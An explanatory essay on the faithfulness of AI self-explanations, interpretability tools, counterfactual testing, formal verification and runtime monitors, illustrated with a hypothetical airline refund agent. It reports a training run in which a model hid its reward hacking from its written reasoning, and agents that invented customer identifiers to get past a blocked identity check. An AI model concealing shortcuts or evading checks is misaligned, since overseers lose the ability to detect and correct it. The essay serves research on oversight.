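An explanation is faithful if it names the real causes of a behavior, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A faithful explanation can give a bad reason. For example, if an airline's agent writes that it accepted a forged certificate because of the hospital letterhead, it may be reporting the cause accurately, and the airline would learn more from that than from a polished paragraph about its refund policy.

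In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe models' explanations of themselves as highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, and they argue that the model has no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's decision. Models also tend to agree with people and flatter them, which makes readers more likely to accept what the models write. People often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

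A true explanation of a model's action has consequences that someone can check, for example by sending the same request with a flexible fare to see whether the model acts differently. The check is indirect because nobody can look up the model's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones.

### The counterfactual test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measurement. They start from the principle that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation of the diagnosis should mention age. Their test has five steps:

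1. Put a question to the model, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a related question that differs from the original in a few respects. This is the counterfactual.
3. Show a predictor, which may be a person or another model, the original question, the answer and the counterfactual. Ask it what the model will answer to the counterfactual.
4. Ask again, this time showing the explanation as well.
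5. Put the counterfactual to the model and score both predictions.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, then

gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

normalized gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Suppose a predictor is right about the refund agent 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them. The explanations added 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 30 percent. A gain of zero means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means that they misled the predictor.

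Step 3, the prediction made without the explanation, is essential because anyone who knows the refund policy can guess much of what the agent will do. An overseer who skipped this step would credit the explanation with those guesses.

The choice of counterfactuals also matters. If they are too close to the original question, the predictor can repeat the original answer, and if they are too far from it, prediction requires knowledge that the explanation could not reasonably contain. For example, an agent's account of why it refused a request about a canceled flight will not help anyone predict how it handles a lost suitcase. Mayne and colleagues took their counterfactuals from existing datasets rather than inventing them, and allowed at most two features to differ.

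### How much a model's own reasons help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Each question was binary, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should spare. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors.

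Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, and closed 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the gap. Part of the remaining gap could not be closed because the models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could close only an estimated 78 percent of the gap, and its explanations closed 36 percent. Averaged over the models, explanations closed 43 percent of the gap on diabetes cases but only 6 percent on the moral dilemmas.

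The researchers classed between 5 and 15 percent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. But hidden bias doesn't seem to be the usual problem. When the task was predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes of sex, race or age made little difference.

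Only part of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes closed 28 to 33 percent of the gap, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. So about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the internal workings of the one it was explaining. The unrelated model could describe how a sensible reader would decide such a case, and the model under test often decided it that way. The remaining tenth appeared in all five model families and is some evidence of self-knowledge.

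The predictors in that study were AI models, but the airline manager is a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a version of the test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question and the answer that a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, with and without its explanation. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that may be due to chance.

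This combination should worry an overseer, because a manager who reads the agent's reasons may feel much surer of what it will do next while hardly predicting it any better. The volunteers' comments suggest how this happens. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and could hurt when they were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer used an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs to predict what the robot would answer about police officers.

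AI predictors gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. The AI predictor agreed with the volunteers on only about 60 percent of the questions that both answered. Results from AI predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much a human overseer would learn.

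The form of the explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the same researchers asked three small open models questions about short passages. They then compared the models' own reasons with explanations that pointed to the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer. A method that alters the passage piece by piece and watches the output had identified those parts. An AI predictor tried to match the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The gains in exact matches, in percentage points, were:

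| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by a model to read well | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The rewritten explanations read more smoothly than the plain template but helped much less. Reasons written after the answer, which are what a refused passenger would normally get, did little better. The chain of thought was the most useful, but much of what it added was information about the passage. One model's chain of thought still improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for the model that wrote it. The chain of thought may also have partly given the answer away. In Hong and Roth's printed example of a success, it includes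 a statement that the passage never mentions the office in the follow-up question, so the predictor had little left to work out.

### Three tools that read a model's internal activity

A system's stated reasons can be wrong, so researchers have tried to explain its actions without relying on them. When a language model processes a request, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer of the network. Activations hold the results of the model's computation so far. People can't read them directly, so interpretability researchers have built several tools that turn them into words.

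A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into another form and rebuild the input from that form. In the sparse version, the new form is a large set of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature gets a label based on the kinds of text that activate it. At the word "certificate" in a refund request, the tool might list features labeled "medical documents", "official paperwork" and "excuses".

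A natural-language autoencoder produces ordinary text instead of a list of features. For the same word, it might generate the statement that the passage concerns a doctor's note supporting a claim for money.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher gives it the activations from a chosen part of the conversation and asks a question such as "Does the model think this document is genuine?"

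These tools seem useful to the manager because they do not depend on the agent's account of itself. But they are also models or products of training, so they can be wrong. Someone still has to check whether their outputs help anyone predict what the agent will do.

### Testing the tools on behavior nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues carried out such a check in August 2026. They first needed a large collection of behaviors with known causes, so they built an automated investigator. It samples 30 model responses to each prompt from real user conversations and flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and sampling again. Another model judges whether the experiments support the explanation.

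One of its cases concerns a short piece of code. A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The function actually returns values from 2 to 11, because the formula produces a whole number from 0 to 9 and then adds 2. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered it. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

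The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Even the false claims named causes that the investigator had thought worth testing. A predictor then read the conversation and judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one of the tools.

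None of the tools helped. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Text alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
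| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers varied how often the predictor could use each tool and how much it got back. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's verdict on 10 to 16 percent of claims, mostly toward "this edit will make no difference". The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made no difference and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did. This change hurts an overseer looking for the cause of a bad decision, because it makes her more likely to dismiss the real cause.

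The researchers found a likely reason when they read the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 true claims. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only three of the claims, or 0.6 percent. The figure was only 1.2 percent even when the researchers checked every position in the conversation instead of just those the predictor had chosen. The predictor mostly had to guess causes from topics that appeared near each other.

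In one case involving an agent, the autoencoder misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals video streamers set, without naming any streamer. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's outputs were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had judged the effect of the default correctly, because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt. In other cases the autoencoder helped, for example by showing that Gemma had memorized a wrong account of a piece of code and would repeat it in any context.

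### Running the experiment directly

Karvonen and colleagues obtained their explanations without any of the three tools, by changing the input and watching what happened. The airline can do the same. An engineer with a test copy of the agent could resend the Spanish request 30 times in Spanish and 30 times in English, then vary the fare, the name and the reason for cancellation in the same way. An automated investigation costs about 1 to 2 dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The airline could investigate 100 refusals a month for 100 to 200 dollars, but it is unlikely to spend 100,000 dollars or more to investigate every request.

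Experiments on inputs cannot explain every behavior. The investigator only considered behaviors that occurred in at least 30 percent of responses to a prompt, since rarer ones are hard to tell from noise. If an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 tries at the same request, 30 samples of an edited version will not reveal the cause. Other behaviors have no cause that would be useful to state. For example, a small change of wording may rename a character in a story from Sarah to Anna. The researchers filtered out such cases, and they found that more capable models produced fewer behaviors with a concrete cause.

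Herrewijnen and colleagues have more general doubts about tests that alter the input. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, and adding a comma can change the output. An altered prompt may also read so unnaturally that the model responds to its oddness. Karvonen and colleagues address some of these objections. They measured rates over 30 responses rather than comparing single answers. They also had an agent redo each edit in its own way and kept only the claims that held up, about 90 percent. The airline would need similar precautions, because one refusal in Spanish and one payment in English would be weak evidence that the language mattered.

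### Why the results differ

A model's own account of itself helps a predictor, while three tools for reading its internal activity do not, partly because the studies set different baselines. Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only an answer before they read the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors saw the whole conversation, including everything the model had written, so a tool could help only by adding information that the conversation lacked. The autoencoder's outputs contained some supporting clue for about half of the true claims, but the clues mostly repeated what the text already showed.

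How much an explanation helps also depends on the strength of the predictor. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, the weaker AI predictor gained about twice as much as the stronger one, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the best available. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. An overseer who already understands the refund policy and knows the agent's habits may therefore gain less from its explanations than a newcomer would.

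The studies also tested different behaviors. When a model predicts heart disease from eight or nine facts about a patient, its account of which facts most affected the prediction will often be right. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior, where the obvious reason is less likely to be the real one. Overseers mostly want explanations for surprising actions, so tests of unexpected behavior are closer to their needs.

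The two teams disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on identical data about the other. Both became much better at the task, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A model with special access to its own workings should have had an advantage. The researchers are unsure why earlier work found one, and suggest that it may be fragile or take more training data to appear. Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether a model's own explanation is more useful than another model's, and found only a small advantage. On either account, an airline shouldn't assume that the agent knows much more about its own decisions than a capable outside model would.

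The tools had looked better in earlier tests called "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and see whether a tool helps an investigator find it. All three tools have helped in such games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves traces that are out of place. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, for example, a tool may show that word's meaning in the activations although nobody has mentioned it. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of a parameter, nothing stands out. If this is right, the tools may be better at revealing that someone secretly trained the refund agent to favor one travel agency than at explaining why it refused a particular passenger.

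Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless. They let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment being predicted. This excluded an important group of methods. The activations may lack the necessary information, in which case researchers would have to study the network's connections. Or the information may be there, and better tools may find it. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying them.

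The most important caveat is that developers want these tools for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test without saying so. The experiments use easier questions about ordinary behavior as a stand-in. Failure on those is a bad sign for the harder questions, but it doesn't prove that the tools fail there.

Defenders of the tools sometimes reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, not confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behavior and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Thinking of possible causes may not be the hard part, at least for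 a single puzzling action. The tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for something strange.

### How written reasoning can lose its value

Even a source of explanations that is informative now can become less so. The clearest example comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here, often called a reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. For example, a refund agent might mark requests as resolved without answering them.

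Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the model's use of language about shortcuts fell by 61 percent over the course of training, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. Anyone who monitored only its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

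A comparable run supports the view that the penalty was responsible. In that run, the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Comparing the two runs is a counterfactual test applied to training history instead of a prompt. Both runs were small experiments, not part of a released model's training, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

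An airline could cause the same problem without doing any retraining itself. Suppose its supplier trains the agent on ratings from airline staff, who can read the agent's reasoning and give lower ratings whenever it mentions a passenger's language. The agent may learn to stop mentioning language while still letting it affect refunds. The manager would then know less about what causes the agent's decisions, even though its explanations would look better.

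Some models can also shape their reasoning to an unusual degree. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. The ability weakens the assumption that whatever influenced an action will appear in the notes, though it does not show that a model hides anything.

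Written reasoning can become less informative simply because models improve, since a model that needs fewer written steps leaves less for an overseer to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

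### From complete explanations to practical monitoring

This trend is one of the reasons Lindsey gives for a change of direction at Anthropic, announced on December 3, 2026. The company's interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how they work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

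The two main practical aims of Anthropic's team are to detect misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its writing and to find the root causes of unwanted behavior, including real incidents. Detection is less demanding than explanation because a monitor that reads activations only has to pick up signs that a model is, say, considering a way around a restriction. It can raise an alarm without establishing what led to it. That may be why tools that did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictors with causes can still be useful as monitors. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

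## Bounding knowledge from formal proof

Testing an airline's refund agent can only put an upper bound on how often it fails. Even three million trials without a failure would not rule out a future one. A mathematical proof can rule out failures within its model because it covers every case in that model, not just a sample. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are integers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), so we know it is always even without testing any pairs.

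Formal verification applies this method to computer systems. Engineers describe the system mathematically, write a specification that states precisely what the system must or must not do, and prove that the system as described meets the specification.

Many specifications are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A system that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, such as the payment that takes the refunds on a booking above its price. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, define the idea for agents. Let *π* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) be the agent's sequence of actions, and let *φ* be a property in a logic that can express order in time, such as "the agent checks the customer's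 identity before it reads their data". The agent's plan is safe in this respect if

*π* ⊨ *φ*,

which means that the sequence satisfies the property.

Engineers often prove safety properties by finding an invariant, a statement about the system that is true at the start and that every possible step leaves true.

### A proof about refunds

Suppose the airline wants never to refund more on a booking than the customer paid. It lets the agent request payments but not make them. A small checking program receives each request and keeps two numbers for the booking: *P*, the amount the customer paid, and *R*, the total refunded so far. When the agent requests a refund of *x* dollars, the program follows two rules:

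1. If *x* > 0 and *R* + *x* ≤ *P*, pay *x* and add *x* to *R*.
2. Otherwise, pay nothing and leave *R* unchanged.

On a 500-dollar booking, the agent could refund 200 dollars twice. The program would reject a third request for 200 dollars, because the total would reach 600.

The invariant is *R* ≤ *P*, and the proof works by induction. Write *R*ₖ for the total after *k* requests.

Start: *R*₀ = 0 and *P* is not negative, so *R*₀ ≤ *P*.

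For the inductive step, suppose *R*ₖ ≤ *P*. If the program pays the next request, then *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ + *x*, and the program has just checked that *R*ₖ + *x* ≤ *P*. If it does not pay, then *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ, which is at most *P* by assumption. In both cases *R*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *P*.

The total starts within the limit and no request can take it over the limit, so it stays there after any number of requests.

The proof holds wherever *x* comes from. The agent might calculate it from the fare, copy it from a fraudster's message or pick it at random. The airline therefore does not need to know anything about the AI model inside the agent, and the proof still holds if the supplier replaces that model.

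But the bound limits only the loss on each booking, not the number of bookings the agent gets wrong. An agent that approved every request could cost the airline 20 million dollars a month without violating the invariant.

### Proofs about the neural network

A proof about the agent's own decisions would be more useful. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but the networks are small by current standards. A typical property is that slight changes to an image do not change the label a network gives it. If *f*(*x*) is the label for image *x*, the claim is that

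*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

There are too many such images to test one by one, so a program called a verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the network could produce across all of them. If the final ranges leave only one possible label, the verifier has proved the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take days.

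An annual competition tests what these methods can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel.

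Even a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as that classifier. Language models also use a basic design, the transformer, that is harder to verify. The competition included two image classifiers with this design, but their creators had cut them down to about 70,000 parameters to make proofs feasible. Even so, the winner proved only 123 of 200 properties.

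Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this has drawbacks. One such network correctly labeled 83.5 percent of a set of small images, but a verifier could prove the label both correct and stable for only 66 percent.

A proof also needs a precisely defined set of inputs. "Every image within *ε* of this one" is such a set, but nobody has a precise description of every way a customer might write about a canceled flight. The competition came closest to this with filters for chatbots, including one that recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The verifier then has to show that the network gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples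 in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a real rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, on problems designed to hide their counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude write it in two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The competition could not show whether those proofs were sound, because the creators of that problem set had removed most of the properties they knew to be false. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

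### Rules checked before each action

An overseer can check what the agent tries to do instead of analyzing the network. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything. They place a monitor between the agent and its tools to check each proposed action against a set of rules and a record of earlier events. This lets the agent use a tool in some circumstances and not in others, rather than withholding it altogether.

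One of their rules blocks any email that goes to an outside address and depends on both untrusted text and secret data. Dependence carries through intermediate steps, so an email based on a summary of a secret file also counts as depending on secret data. Suppose a fraudster's refund request tells the agent to send him another passenger's passport details. If the agent obeyed, the monitor would block the email because it would depend on both the fraudster's message and the passenger's record.

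Rules can also govern the order of actions. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, wrote such rules for the airline tasks in a successor to tau-bench. One of them lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation:

∀*c* ∈ Cancel, ∃*c*′ ∈ NotFlown: *c*′ ≺ *c*, id(*c*′) = id(*c*), result(*c*′) = true.

Before every cancellation *c*, a check *c*′ on the same reservation must have confirmed that no flight had been flown.

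He and colleagues apply the rules twice. Before the agent uses any tool, it writes a plan of steps and conditions, and a verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and reaches an end. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and cancels it. The verifier rejects the plan because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. A monitor then tests each action as the agent carries out the plan. This second check is needed because the agent may depart from its plan, and because the verifier sometimes fails to prove that the plan obeys every rule within the permitted number of attempts.

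Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the monitor sees every relevant action before it takes effect, its record of events is accurate, nobody tampers with it, and the rules express what the user wants. If the rules permit a harmful action, the guarantee does not cover it.

### Models of the outside world

An overseer often cares less about an action than about its consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof to those consequences. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

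Such a guarantee can allow for chance. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research program, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is

*P*(harm | system acts) − *P*(harm | system does nothing) ≤ *δ*,

where both probabilities come from the world model and *δ* is the largest increase that people will accept.

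Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. For example, to show that a control system will settle into a stable state, engineers can find a quantity, rather like energy, that keeps falling until the system reaches that state. An AI system could search for such a quantity for a power grid, and engineers could check the result with a small program they trust, without having to trust the AI.

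A guarantee that covers more of the world requires a model that is accurate about more of it. Engineers have good equations for much of a power grid, but an airline that wanted to prove that fraud will cost it less than 100,000 dollars a month would need a model of how many people will attempt fraud and what tricks they will invent. The induction proof above needed no such model because it concerned only the checking program's own payments.

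### Turning a policy into a specification

For each of these proofs, someone has to turn an ordinary requirement into a formal one. Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed the language's grammar in 96.1 percent of its translations but got the meaning right in only 24.8 percent. The best model with special training reached 34.2 percent.

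A verifier cannot detect such a mistake, because it checks the system against whatever specification it receives. Suppose the airline's policy promises "refunds for canceled flights within seven days". This could mean that the customer must apply within seven days or that the airline must pay within seven days. Both readings translate into valid formulas, and an agent can satisfy one while violating the other.

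Newer models may translate better than GPT-4o did, but He and colleagues still used a model only to draft the rules. They then went through each policy clause by clause themselves and added rules the model had missed. This is practical for an airline because the same rules apply to every request.

### What the agent does after a block

A monitor that blocks unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent finishes its work safely. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate:

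SSR = (tasks completed both correctly and safely) / (all tasks).

In one study the review covers, two small open models performed customer-service tasks from tau-bench while a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of their unsafe actions. In most settings, the models completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried another, often inventing customer identifiers to get past an identity check. The review calls this loss the "verifier tax".

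Blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions does not establish a bound. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would more likely than not succeed by its twelfth attempt, since the chance that all twelve are blocked is 0.94¹², or about 48 percent. Dantas and colleagues class that study's method as heuristic rather than formal, so its result is not evidence that a proof failed, but it does show that an overseer should expect agents to try again.

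Later results suggest that good design can avoid the loss. When the monitor in He and colleagues' system blocks an action, the agent can see which steps of its plan remain. The four models tested broke none of the rules on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, and on average completed 1.7 times as many tasks as they did with the best competing method. The perfect compliance was expected, because the monitor enforced the same rules used for scoring. The higher completion rate is more informative, since blocking alone would not have produced it. Agent-C, a system in the review, instead replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

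The review by Dantas and colleagues is better evidence that these problems exist than of how large they are. They graded their nine principal claims on a scale adapted from medical research and gave seven of them the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Those seven include the translation result and the verifier tax, each of which comes from a single benchmark or study. One person did the review's original screening, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

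### Three gaps between a proof and the world

A system can fail even when the proof about it is valid, because the specification or the model may be wrong, or something the proof doesn't cover may break.

The airline's invariant, for instance, holds even if the agent sends one passenger's refund to another passenger's card, because the specification does not cover who receives the money. One of He and colleagues' rules requires the amount of a refund to depend on data from the reservation. On its own, that rule would allow a refund of twice the fare, since that amount also depends on the reservation.

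The induction proof also assumes that the program handles one request at a time. Suppose two requests for 300 dollars arrive together on a 500-dollar booking, and two copies of the program both read *R* = 0 before either updates it. Both requests pass the check, and the customer receives 600 dollars. The proof also assumes that *P* never changes. If the customer's bank reverses the original payment after the refund, the customer has paid nothing but keeps the refund.

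Finally, the proof does not cover the payment company's software, which might receive one instruction twice and pay twice. It also does not cover airline staff who issue refunds through another system without updating *R*.

Failures like these have occurred in software with far more elaborate proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each spreads its work over several computers that have to keep their data consistent, and each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

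| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible software libraries could make IronFleet's tools approve an incorrect program |
| Unproved code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide an extra command inside a request to Verdi and make it return wrong data |

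Wrong models and unproved code often occurred together. Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its unproved connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old data. The proof was valid, but only for the reliable network that the algorithm assumed.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none, though mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs therefore seem to have worked where they applied. The failures occurred mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, so testing is most useful there. The researchers built a set of boundary tests that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An airline could do the same by sending its payment company the same instruction twice in a trial. Three research prototypes are too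 few to show how often proved systems fail in general, and the researchers may have missed bugs elsewhere.

### The dispute over proof-based safety

Few people dispute that proofs can make software more reliable, but they disagree about how much of an AI system's behavior proofs can cover. Manheim and Homewood require a complete formal description for built-in limits, but designers cannot provide one for an agent that meets new situations every day. Antithesis, a software testing company, found bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. It concludes that code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions. But Antithesis also calls formal verification "a great starting point" and expects that programs written without a formal specification would have far more bugs.

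Defenders of proof accept that specifications can be wrong. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit carefully. She sees this as a good use of human attention, because AI agents now write more software than people can review. In the airline's case, a manager could read the one-line limit on refunds and leave the rest of the proof to a machine. The results on translation suggest that even this smaller job is difficult.

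In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to cheat than tests. An AI system can write code that passes a given set of tests without working properly, but a proof has to hold for all cases. In HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human labor for large systems, but AI may now do much of that work.

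The defenders' best evidence comes from software, where engineers can write fairly complete specifications and models. That evidence gives little support to guarantees that depend on predicting people, such as a limit on the airline's total losses from fraud.

### The Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest part of the practical test of this argument through Safeguarded AI, a program that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The program's goals were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone uses them.

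In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The program moved the £18 million set aside for that team into mathematical tools that such models could use.

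By May 2026 Ammann was program director. In her thesis, she gives a second reason for changing course, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

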